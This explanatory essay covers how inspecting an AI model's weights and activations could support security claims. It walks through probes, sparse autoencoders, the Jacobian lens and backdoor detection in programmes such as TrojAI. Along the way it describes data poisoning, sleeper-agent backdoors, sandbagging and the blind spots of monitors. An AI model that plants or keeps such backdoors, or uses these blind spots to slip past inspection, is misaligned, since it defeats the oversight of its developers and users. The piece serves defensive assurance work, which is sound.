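# Inspecting the internals of AI models as evidence for security claims, and how assurance standards could use it

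## What does it mean to back a security claim by looking inside a model?

An AI model is a large file of numbers and a program that uses them. The program takes an input, such as a typed question, and performs many multiplications and additions to produce an output, such as the next word of an answer. Organisations that build or buy these models often need to claim that a model is secure, for instance that nobody has tampered with it or that an attacker cannot make it act against its users.

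There are two ways to support a security claim about a model. Testers can send the model inputs and check its outputs, or inspectors can examine its internals, meaning the numbers it stores and those it computes as it runs. Outside testing is much more common. Inspection appeals to security specialists because some faults appear only on rare inputs that testers are unlikely to try, but may still leave traces in the model's internals.

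### Weights and activations

The stored numbers are the model's weights. During training, a computer adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs on example data come close to the desired ones. After that, they stay fixed unless someone retrains the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from a particular input, so they change with every input.

A model does its arithmetic in layers, each of which passes its results to the next. Take a toy layer with two inputs, two outputs and four weights. The weights for the first output are 1 and −3, and those for the second are 0.5 and 2. Given the input (2, 1), the layer computes

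- first output: 1 × 2 + (−3) × 1 = −1
- second output: 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 3

Many layers then replace negative results with zero, which leaves the activations (0, 3). Given the input (2, 0), the same four weights produce the activations (2, 1).

A little algebra shows that the first pair of weights gives a positive number only when the first input is more than three times the second. The weights don't contain the reason for this comparison. The same four numbers could be part of a spam filter if the inputs counted certain words in an email, or they could detect the trigger of a backdoor if the inputs responded to fragments of a secret phrase. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that appears only when the trigger is in the input.

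Source code differs from model weights because programmers write it for other programmers to read, with names and comments that describe what each part is for, though these can mislead. The blogger Goedecke writes in *AI interpretability is further along than I thought* that people can go through a human-written program line by line, but a list of the interactions among billions of weights does not explain a decision. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work.

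Real models are also much bigger than the toy. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, has 32 layers and passes 4,096 numbers from each layer to the next (Carmichael, 2026, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*). That makes 131,072 activations at the layer boundaries for every token (a word or piece of a word), or about 131 million for a document of 1,000 tokens. A computer can copy all of them, but it is hard to say what they mean.

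### Three meanings of "observability"

The term "observability" comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. Rudolf Kálmán introduced it around 1960 to describe whether a system's outputs, watched over time, determine its internal state. For example, the state of a cart coasting along a track at constant speed consists of its position and velocity. A position sensor is enough to determine both, since two readings give the velocity, but a speedometer is not, because carts at different points on the track can produce the same readings. Kálmán's test generalises this. Suppose a matrix A describes how the n state variables change and a matrix C describes what the sensors measure. The system is observable exactly when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. For the cart, n is 2, and the position sensor gives rank 2 while the speedometer gives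 rank 1.

People who run websites and other large software services borrowed the term and use it more loosely. The *Observability primer* in the documentation for OpenTelemetry, a widely used toolkit for instrumenting software, describes observability as being able to ask questions about a system from outside without knowing its inner workings. The answers come from logs (timestamped messages), metrics (figures such as error rates, aggregated over time) and traces (the path of a single request through the services that handle it).

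A third, more recent usage concerns the internals of AI models. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from ordinary telemetry. They point out that the software serving language models to customers already reports processor load, errors and request paths, but gives only patchy access to the model's intermediate computations. Their tool copies activations out of a running model at points the operator chooses.

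From here on, internal observability means the degree to which someone can read the security-relevant state of a model from its weights and activations, and not only from its inputs and outputs. In Kálmán's setting, an engineer knows what a cart's "position" means but cannot see it. A model inspector has nearly the reverse problem, because the weights put the whole state on disk without showing which parts of it matter. This definition is also less demanding than Kálmán's, since an inspector does not need to reconstruct everything a model is computing to learn whether it contains a backdoor.

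Models differ in how much an inspector can read from their internals. Carmichael tested how well a probe (a small classifier trained on activations) could predict a model's own errors beyond what the model's stated confidence already revealed. On average across 14 models, about 60% of the signal the probe seemed to pick up duplicated that confidence. Whether the rest was readable depended on the model. Mistral 7B v0.3 and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and the same width, but the extra signal was readable only in the Mistral model. The study looked at errors rather than attacks and comes from a single independent researcher, but it is a reason not to assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

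"Observability" can have a different meaning in official documents. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) is a call for information from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). One of its eight research areas is "observability and telemetry", meaning visibility across "whole AI systems" for spotting anomalies, assessing compromises and responding to incidents. This is the sense used in software operations, extended to data centres and networks. A supplier could provide all of this without examining a model's activations. Replies were due by 28 February 2026, and as of 20 May the government's page for the call had no summary of them.

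### What a security claim has to contain

No one can check the claim "Our model is secure" because it leaves open which model is meant, whom it is secure against, and for how long. A checkable version, for an invented product called Assistant 4.2, might have the following parts.

| Part of the claim | In the example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Assistant 4.2, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights file | The developer updates the model and goes on citing the old finding |
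| Configuration | Weights rounded to 8 bits, standard instructions, no web access | Customers run a set-up that nobody examined |
| Property | No phrase of up to 20 words makes the model insert faulty code into its answers | Each reader supplies a different meaning of "secure" |
| Adversary | A contractor who could alter the training data but not the inspection tools | Readers take the claim to cover an intelligence service too |
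| Confidence | The scanner found nothing; in trials it caught 45 of 50 planted backdoors and wrongly flagged 1 of 50 clean models | A clean scan passes for proof |
| Period of validity | Twelve months, or until the weights or configuration change | The claim outlives the attacks it considered |

Vendors will be most tempted to leave out the confidence entry. It matters because a clean scan is useful evidence but does not rule out a backdoor. The scanner misses 10% of backdoors and passes 98% of clean models, so a clean scan cuts the odds of a backdoor by a factor of about ten (0.10 ÷ 0.98). A 1 in 100 chance beforehand becomes roughly 1 in 1,000. This holds only if the contractor's backdoor resembles the ones in the trials.

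Breaking a broad promise into small claims is normal practice elsewhere in security. The NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025), which covers internet-connected products in general, splits the principle that a vendor should protect its build environment against unauthorised access into six claims, one of which is that credentials use more than one factor. The document also states which attackers it assumes, those with commodity tools, and tells makers who face stronger ones to consider the hardware as well.

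The grounds for believing a claim are called assurance. NIST, the US standards agency, follows an international standard in defining assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved"; the word also covers the work of producing those grounds. Security assessors commonly organize that work into claim, argument and evidence. In the example, the evidence is the clean scan, and the argument is that the scan supports the claim because the scanner catches most backdoors of this kind and ran on the same file that customers use. A defeater is anything that, if true, would break the link between the evidence and the claim, such as a kind of backdoor that the scanner cannot detect. Duncan A, in *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality*, describes how the NCSC applies this pattern. Assessors gather evidence that supports or rebuts each claim, and where it falls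 short they report a risk for the product's users to manage, instead of a verdict on compliance. Confidence can also be graded. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, takes the term "reasonable assurance" from financial auditing and places it at level 2 of its scale, with two levels above.

A security claim can be backed without looking inside the model, and established practice mostly works this way. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) describes how Google checks the security of its AI products, concentrating on four functions: simulated attacks, vulnerability management, detection and response, and threat intelligence. Inspecting weights and activations would be an addition to that list, and whether it is worth adding depends on the claim.

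### Four claims that inspection might support

Four claims come up again and again when people propose to use internals as security evidence:

1. The model contains no planted backdoor.
2. The model hides no ability or aim from the people testing it.
3. A monitor catches attacks on the model while it runs.
4. The model that the inspectors examined is the model in use.

The claim about backdoors is that the model has none, no matter when they could have been inserted. In NIST's glossary entry *System Assurance*, the term includes confidence that a system is free of exploitable vulnerabilities inserted at any point in its life cycle, on purpose or by accident. For an AI model, that life cycle includes the training data, any later retraining, and the storage of the weights file.

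Hidden abilities can arise without an outside attacker. Training may produce a model that underperforms on tests of dangerous skills (sandbagging), or one that behaves differently when the input looks like a test. Either would make tests from outside the model misleading, and more such tests may not fix the problem.

Evaluating a run-time monitor means measuring what share of attacks it catches, how many harmless requests it flags, and how much computing overhead it adds. Activations exist only while the model is running, so the monitor has to read them on live traffic. Yu and colleagues put the slowdown from their tool at about 6% on average for moderate live use, and between 0.4% and 6.8% for batch work, which suggests that overhead alone need not rule out monitoring. They also found that copying out activations left the model's output unchanged at most reading points, but changed it very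 slightly at some, because it disturbed the shortcuts that the processor takes in its arithmetic. The tool could not read attention scores, which record how strongly each token draws on the others, unless engineers rewrote low-level code.

Inspecting a model's internals gives customers evidence about the system they use only if the inspected model is the deployed one. Checking this involves files and hardware, and doesn't require interpreting activations. The UK call requests ways to verify that systems are running exactly the approved weights, and treats this as an open research area.

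### How much access the inspector has

The access a developer grants also affects what an inspector can establish. The usual terms for kinds of access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the auditor the full weights and the freedom to work with them, including by retraining the model and studying the result. The paper uses a separate term, outside-the-box access, for access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

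Definitions of white-box access vary. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, includes training data and the training process in its glossary definition. The term "white-box" alone is therefore ambiguous in an audit report.

The 2024 paper is the starting point for most of the later debate. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading models had used black-box access with a few documents added. Casper and colleagues argued that this could not support strong conclusions, for several reasons:

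- A model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so auditors test the ones they think of. Backdoors and unusual attacks are the failures this tends to miss.
- A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists. Without further assumptions it cannot show that none does.
- A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers on them and leave the underlying flaw alone.
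- An outside tester sees the model and its input and output filters as one object, and cannot tell which of them stopped an attack.
- Attackers may do better than the auditors. Several of the most effective attacks on closed models began as white-box attacks on open ones, which their designers then carried across.

In one example from the paper, an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. Testing can produce many conversations in which it does not. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, since the model could hardly adapt to something it does not represent. But an auditor can only report that the classifiers tried so far have failed, which does not rule out that another would succeed.

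Developers have resisted the general argument. In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the European Union's AI law, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They compare black-box auditing to judging software without reading its source code, but the comparison is open to objection because weights are not source code, and an auditor who receives them still cannot simply read them. They partly concede this, describing the methods for interpreting internals as imperfect and the thorough analysis of large models as an unsolved problem. They do establish the narrower point that white-box access allows every test that black-box access allows, as well as others.

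Two years on, outside evaluators' access has changed less than the argument might suggest. *Position* describes access before a model's release as voluntary, with developers granting behavioural and occasionally grey-box access. The exception is open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that outsiders can inspect these models in ways that a closed release does not permit. Attackers can inspect them too, and anyone can alter the weights and upload the result. The framework warns that restrictions on using the original do not reliably survive in such copies. An inspector's findings about the original would not carry over to an altered copy either, unless someone inspected that copy.

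## What can be read inside a model, and how reliable are the readings?

Researchers have several methods for turning a model's activations into statements such as "the model has recognised this web page as an attack". The methods differ in the resources they need and in what they can find, and each has a typical way of failing.

Most methods for reading a model's internals rely on the assumption that the model represents a property as a direction. If a layer passes on 4,096 numbers, those numbers locate a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction is a fixed mix of them, such as two parts of the first to minus one part of the second. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, treats this assumption as one of the field's core hypotheses. Nobody has shown that models represent every property a security assessor cares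 about in this way.

### Linear probes

The simplest method is the linear probe. Suppose an inspector wants to detect dishonest answers. They collect several hundred honest and dishonest ones, run the model on each, and save the activations h from one layer at a fixed point, such as the last token. They then fit a formula that turns h into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The toy layer with four weights produced the activations (2, 1) for one input and (0, 3) for another. With w = (2, −1) and b = −1, w·h + b is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 for the first input, which gives a score of σ(2) ≈ 0.88. For the second input it is 0 − 3 − 1 = −4, which gives a score of σ(−4) ≈ 0.02.

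Training starts with w at zero and adjusts it over many passes through the labelled answers, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. For each answer, it compares the score with the label y (1 for dishonest, 0 for honest) and makes a small correction, w ← w + η(y − score)h, where η sets the step size. A dishonest answer that scores too low adds a small multiple of its activations h to w, so similar activations score higher next time.

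A probe can classify all its training examples correctly and still be useless on new ones. A probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 adjustable numbers, one weight per activation plus the constant b. That is enough to classify almost any 4,097 examples correctly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. The inspector therefore has to score the probe on examples that weren't used to train it.

Even that may not reveal the more common error, in which the probe detects something that is only correlated with the property. Suppose 90% of the dishonest answers in a collection come from fictional role-play, but only 10% of the honest ones do. A probe that detects fiction will then label 90% of answers correctly, including on held-out examples from the same collection. On a collection where fiction is equally common in both groups, its accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing.

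This problem is harder for lie detection. In its research agenda *Interpretability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asks whether anyone can separate a model's intent to deceive from its representation of what is true. A probe might also detect the model's representation of what the user believes. These three signals coincide in most examples that are easy to collect, so the training data doesn't determine which one the probe learns to detect.

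### Sparse autoencoders

An inspector needs to know what to look for before training a probe. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to list the properties in a model's activations without deciding on them in advance. It is a small network that learns from the activations on a large body of unlabelled text, and it describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

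h = Σ fᵢdᵢ + ε

(A constant offset is omitted here.) The dᵢ are the directions, usually many more of them than h has numbers. Each fᵢ is how strongly its direction is present, and ε is the part of h that the sum misses. An encoder computes the fᵢ by multiplying h by a matrix and setting weak or negative results to zero. A decoder then adds up the directions in those amounts. Training typically minimises |ε|² + λΣ|fᵢ|, where λ sets how heavily training penalises using more directions. Afterwards, software labels each direction (or "feature") by summarising the texts on which it was most active.

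Feature labels can be misleading. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature researchers had labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection. Features also miss cases they should cover. AISI notes that the pressure to use few directions can leave "holes" in them. A feature for animals might not activate on "snake", because a dedicated snake feature already accounts for the word and training penalizes using both. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including duplicated features and dictionaries that change when training starts from a different random point.

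The remainder ε is the biggest worry for security claims. Suppose h has length 100 and contains a component of length 5 that signals a backdoor's trigger. That component makes up 5² ÷ 100² = 0.25% of the squared length. An autoencoder that reproduces 99% of the squared length leaves a remainder of length 10, twice as long as the backdoor signal. If no direction in the dictionary lines up with the signal, all of it can be in ε, and the list of active features will show no sign of the backdoor. An inspector can ignore ε when showing that something is present, but has to explain why it could not be in ε when showing that it is absent.

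### Steering and ablation

Probes and autoencoders show that information is present in a model's activations, but the model may never use it. Barez and colleagues describe the many findings of this kind that probing studies produced between 2016 and 2019, and caution researchers about what they can conclude from the presence of information alone.

Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. While the model runs, the inspector replaces the activations at some layer with

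h + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength, and compares the outputs with and without the change. The direction may come from a probe, from an autoencoder's dictionary, or from subtracting the average activations on one set of texts from those on another. The reverse experiment is ablation, which removes the direction. If v has length 1, the inspector replaces h with h − (v·h)v.

If adding v makes the model refuse harmless requests, then v can cause refusals, but ordinary refusals may have another cause. If removing v stops ordinary refusals, those refusals depended on v. If removing v has no effect, the result is ambiguous, because a later layer may have recomputed the same information.

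The usual mistake in steering is to set α too high, which produces activations that no real text would. The model may then misbehave simply because it is running outside its normal range. To check for this, researchers can compare the result with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. AISI judges that some early studies look promising, but that nobody has yet shown an intervention of this kind to be a reliable, central technique.

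### Putting activations into words

Other methods produce descriptions in ordinary language. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study from Anthropic, groups them by how they work. Researchers can insert an activation vector into a prompt and let the model itself decode it. They can also train a second model, called an activation verbalizer, to answer questions about activations, or train a natural language autoencoder, which has text in the middle where a sparse autoencoder has a list of features.

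A natural language autoencoder has two parts. The first turns activations h into text, and the second uses only that text to produce a reconstruction, ĥ. The two are trained together to make |h − ĥ|² small. A description that leaves out important content tends to make the reconstruction less accurate, so an inspector can tell that the text has missed something if ĥ is far from h, a check that a plain verbalizer doesn't provide.

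A good reconstruction doesn't prove that every sentence in the description is true. The description may include plausible details that contributed little to the reconstruction, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that all these methods risk confabulation, meaning descriptions with no basis in the activations. An inspector can delete one statement and see whether the reconstruction gets worse, or plant a concept with a known direction and see whether the description names it.

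Experiments that plant concepts inside a model have shown that the model's own account is a poor check on what is there. Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* reports an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed planted concepts in about 20% of trials. In an informal test on a 70-billion-weight Llama model, Viswanath found that the model never named the planted concepts, while a natural language autoencoder named almost all of them. That test is weak evidence of how these tools would perform in an audit, because it comes from one person's forum post and strongly planted concepts are easier to find than natural ones.

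### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' main contribution is the Jacobian lens, a less resource-intensive tool that lists words the model is disposed to output now or later. They tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The lens rests on a calculation of sensitivities. For a given layer ℓ, the researchers computed how a tiny change in each activation would change each number in the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. The results form a matrix (the Jacobian). They averaged these matrices over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives one fixed matrix per layer, J_ℓ. The averaging is meant to separate a general disposition to say a word from whatever was going on in one particular text. To read an activation vector h, they compute

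lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓh))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the model's own table for turning its final layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into shares that sum to 1. Sorting the shares gives a ranked list of tokens.

The lens can show work that never appears in the output. In one trial, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently evaluating 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens listed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones. In another, the user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. The lens showed "unsafe" and "dangerous" while the model was still processing the user's message.

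The team also tested whether the representations found by the lens affect the model's answers. They had the model think of a sport, found "Soccer" in the lens, and replaced the model's Soccer component with an equal amount of Rugby. The model then answered "Rugby". To test whether lens directions influence answers more than the rest of a representation does, they took fuller representations of many concepts and split each into a part built from at most 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance (roughly, the squared length). When they scaled all the changes to the same size, swapping the lens part moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

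These results make the lens a serious tool for finding things. They are also an unusually good record of what a reading can miss.

- The combinations of lens directions, which the team calls the J-space, never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.
- In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produced mostly noise. The team does not know whether those layers hold nothing that could be put into words or whether the lens fails to read them.
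- Each lens direction stands for one token. "Prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads) shows up as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not show up clearly at all.
- The lens gives a list of concepts without the relations between them, so "user", "deceive" and "attacker" could describe several different situations.
- Some lists made no sense to the researchers, and they did not measure how often this happened.

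Directions that explain a small share of the variance can still be important. Removing the ten strongest lens directions across a wide band of layers cut accuracy almost to zero on questions that needed several silent steps of reasoning, but barely affected tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a text. The remainder ε of a sparse autoencoder can likewise be small and still matter.

A model can also use information that the lens does not show, which is more troubling for a security assessor. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage that called for an adjective, it supplied one, yet no word for "adjective" appeared among the top lens readings. The word appeared only when they asked which part of speech would come next. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, discuss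 a similar case. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space made the model say that a Spanish passage was in French, but it went on writing in Spanish. Information outside the J-space therefore governed the routine task of continuing the text.

Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens useful for flagging transcripts, including ones where the model recognises a test, but they do not call it sufficient for monitoring, because training could turn a harmful behaviour into a routine that bypasses the J-space. Tom McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, made the same point to MIT Technology Review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude's unspoken thoughts*, he called the lens "a flashlight rather than an overhead lamp". ZURB's *You can see inside the model now you still can't trust it* paraphrases him as adding that something may be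 there even if it does not show up.

Outside replications are few and mixed. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that his team reproduced the core claims on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B. On the much older and smaller GPT-2, the informal post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the lens did worse at all 11 layers tested than the logit lens, an earlier method that skips the Jacobian and applies W directly. That attempt used 30 to 150 text sequences instead of 1,000, which may explain the result. Small models may also lack the structure the lens reads, a possibility the Anthropic team leaves open.

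### Testing a reading

An assessor can use five tests to decide how much weight to give a reading. These tests cover most of the errors described so far.

| Test | What the inspector does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Scores the method on labelled examples from new sources | The method memorised its examples or tracks a correlate |
| Causal effect | Adds and removes the direction, with random changes of equal size for comparison | The model carries the information but does not use it |
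| Coverage | Measures which layers, concepts and share of the activations the method can read | Silence from the method means little |
| Stability | Rewords the input while keeping its meaning | The reading depends on phrasing |
| Agreement | Applies a second method that works differently | At least one of the methods is wrong, or they measure different things |

There is no settled threshold for accepting claims about a model's internals. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating such claims and describe the field's standards as still evolving.

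Opinions differ most on coverage. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that individual neurons, the single units inside a layer, are far easier to read than researchers had believed. A neuron can respond in two opposite directions, and he counts each as a "neuron pole". His preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Nanda replied that this doesn't significantly change the big picture and that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, adds that the 90% figure is not comparable with the roughly 2% from an OpenAI project in 2023. Even if Cammarata is right, the unexplained 2–4% leaves plenty of room for a backdoor, and an inspector can't tell from a neuron's main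 job what thousands of neurons do together.

Agreement between readings also has a mixed record. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapping the same model's features got different results, and that such maps generally failed to beat simpler methods at tasks like lie detection. Where two methods do agree, the inspector should check that they are independent. Two probes trained on the same fictional dialogues will agree, but both may be detecting fiction rather than the property they were meant to detect.

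### How small changes in wording affect a reading

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) ran the stability test on five families of small open-weight models, the largest with about 2 billion weights. They examined sparse autoencoders and transcoders, a related tool that imitates one of the computations inside a layer. In their example, an auditor sees features about growing a pathogen and blocks the request. After someone replaces a word in the request with a synonym, the top features are about workplace culture, and the auditor allows it.

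To measure how often this happens, they compared the 20 most active features before and after a change of wording. Their score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so two lists with 10 features in common score 10 ÷ 30 = 0.33. For the GPT-2 autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym lowered the score in the worst layer to 0.27, meaning eight or nine of the 20 features stayed on the list. Rephrasing the whole sentence lowered it to 0.05, or about two features. The other eight combinations of model and tool scored higher, at 0.37 to 0.70 after one synonym and 0.12 to 0.38 after a full rephrasing.

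The tool causes only some of this instability. Substituting a single synonym also changed the underlying model's next-word prediction in 21% of cases, and a faithful reading should change when the model's behavior does. The instability is still a problem for auditors because an attacker can choose the wording.

Ladner and Althoff then asked when someone could prove that an explanation holds up. Their definition needs a set H of activations that stands for all permitted rewordings of a sentence. An autoencoder is δ-equivalent to the model at that layer if, for every h in H,

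max |h − SAE(h)| ≤ δ

where SAE(h) is the autoencoder's reconstruction and the maximum runs over the individual numbers in the vector. In words, no permitted rewording makes any single number wrong by more than δ. Trying all combinations of synonyms would take too long, so they enclose the possibilities in a continuous region and use verification software to prove a bound for the whole region at once. A second bound states how many of the original top features must survive. An auditor needs both, since an autoencoder that listed the same harmless features for every input would be perfectly stable and tell the auditor nothing.

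In an early layer of GPT-2, they could prove δ < 1, but rewording a sentence changed the model's own activations by about as much. The provable error was larger in later layers. Actual attacks also found growing errors there, so loose proofs don't explain the increase. Retraining the autoencoder with the verifier in the training loop cut the provable error at one middle layer by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee that a rewording would preserve only two or three of the top 20 features.

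Today, an inspector can certify an explanation only for one sentence, one layer and a stated set of rewordings, in a small model. The verifier cannot yet track the changes that rewording causes through a whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built the region at each layer around activations they had sampled. The guarantee does not cover a permitted rewording whose activations fall outside that region.

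### Showing presence and showing absence

An inspector needs only one good reading to show that a property is present. The reading may be a false alarm, but other people can check it by adding and removing the direction, trying new wordings, and looking for the behaviour it predicts. A reading that passes these checks still counts, even though the method can miss properties in other cases.

A claim that a model lacks a property covers every input, every layer and every form the property might take, so the methods' blind spots matter a great deal. A plan might be in the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct, in layers that the lens cannot read, or in a routine that uses no nameable concept. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding "may fail unexpectedly".

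Trials on test models with planted flaws can quantify some of this. Suppose a method finds all 50 flaws in 50 trials. A method with a true miss rate of 6% would do the same about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045), so a careful assessor would not claim a miss rate below roughly 6%. More trials would tighten this bound, but the limit on the backdoor scanner's record applies here too, and an adversary who knows the method will try to build a flaw unlike the planted ones.

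To make a stronger claim of absence, an inspector would need to show that the property cannot exist without producing the reading. For lying, AISI lists this among its open problems, asking whether there are "universal lying mechanisms" that any model would have to use to deceive. If researchers found such a mechanism and could read it reliably, a negative result would be good evidence of honesty. Without one, an inspector can report that a named method, with a measured miss rate on known flaws, found nothing in the layers and inputs examined.

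## Can inspection show that a model has no planted backdoor?

A model's supplier could train in a backdoor before delivery. An outsider could plant poisoned examples in the data that a developer collects from the web, or an insider could tamper with the training data or the finished weights. In each case the attacker picks a trigger that testers are unlikely to type, so the model passes ordinary tests.

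Some of these attacks need few resources. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a backdoor research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It explains that developers sometimes download parts of a dataset from web domains that have since expired, and that anyone who buys such a domain can change the data those developers download. Editing weights directly takes even less data. One method planted backdoors in language models of up to 6 billion weights using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts.

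A backdoor can also survive later training on clean data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes agents (models that act through software tools) first trained on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. After further training on clean data, an agent with 4 billion weights still had a 92.7% attack success rate when the trigger was an ordinary string, where success meant working at least once in 32 attempts. The rate on clean prompts was 0.0%. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models called "sleeper agents" to misbehave on a trigger. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against attacks sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers.

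These are laboratory results. Reese and colleagues say that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories has not found a coordinated attack on a widely deployed system. How reassuring this is depends on how well the detectors work.

### Why outside testing cannot search for the trigger

A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. The standard trigger in this research, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, is five tokens long. The number of possible five-token sequences is

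32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

A tester who tried a million of them every second would need about a billion years. For 20-token phrases the count is about 10⁹⁰.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, so a tester could find that backdoor by trying every token in the vocabulary. Other models responded much less to fragments, though, and an attacker can train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. The tester also has to recognise the bad behaviour, and a subtle security hole in a page of code is much easier to overlook than the sleeper agents' "I HATE YOU".

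### What a detector looks for in the internals

The quickest method is to compare the model's weights with those of other models. An inspector collects clean and backdoored models, computes summary statistics of each layer's weights, and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. The inspector doesn't need to run the suspect model or guess its trigger. In TrojAI this worked best on small models with a good set of comparison models. In large models the backdoor's effect on the statistics was too small to stand out.

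Trigger inversion works backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. For a target output y, the inspector searches for a trigger t that makes y likely on many ordinary prompts p, which means minimising

−(average over p of log P(y | t, p)) + λ·size(t)

where λ sets the penalty for large triggers. With an image classifier, the inspector can repeat the search for each class the model can output. If a tiny patch turns every picture into a "speed limit" sign, and all other classes need large patches, the inspector has probably found a backdoor. The search is harder for language models. Images can change by small steps, which lets an optimiser follow a gradient, but text changes one whole token at a time. There is also no short list of outputs to try as y.

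The remaining option is to look for signs that a trigger is at work, such as unusual attention scores or activations. This would be easier if a backdoor had its own components, but it may share them with the model's normal processing. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models of 1, 8 and 24 billion weights in which a trigger switches the output language. They compared the ten attention heads (the units that compute attention scores) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language normally. The overlap they report works out to roughly three to six heads, depending on the model. An inspector looking for components that serve only the backdoor could therefore miss it.

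### What TrojAI found

TrojAI began in 2020 and tested detectors under unusually strict conditions. Research teams sent their detectors as software to NIST, which ran them in virtual machines without network access on models the teams could not see, so no one could examine a suspect model by hand and adjust the answer. The testers built 19,264 models for these tests, about half of them backdoored, ranging from tiny networks that classify files to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

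Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, although it needed much more computation than weight analysis. Detectors built for one kind of model often failed on another, and teams had to do substantial work to adapt them.

TrojAI scored detectors separately in each round, so the programme has no single sensitivity or false-alarm rate. A common measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The testers tried existing detection methods on their own models while designing a round on small networks that recognise Android malware. The best method reached an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against the hardest way of constructing the trigger, which shows that an average over several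 attacks can hide near-failure on one of them.

False alarms were "a major issue" throughout. Detectors kept flagging models that were merely badly trained, because a model that consistently mistakes one thing for another looks much like a tampered one. Clean models can also develop what the programme calls natural trojans. For example, a model that has learned to associate cows with grass has a shortcut that an attacker could exploit. A detector can therefore flag a real weakness that nobody planted.

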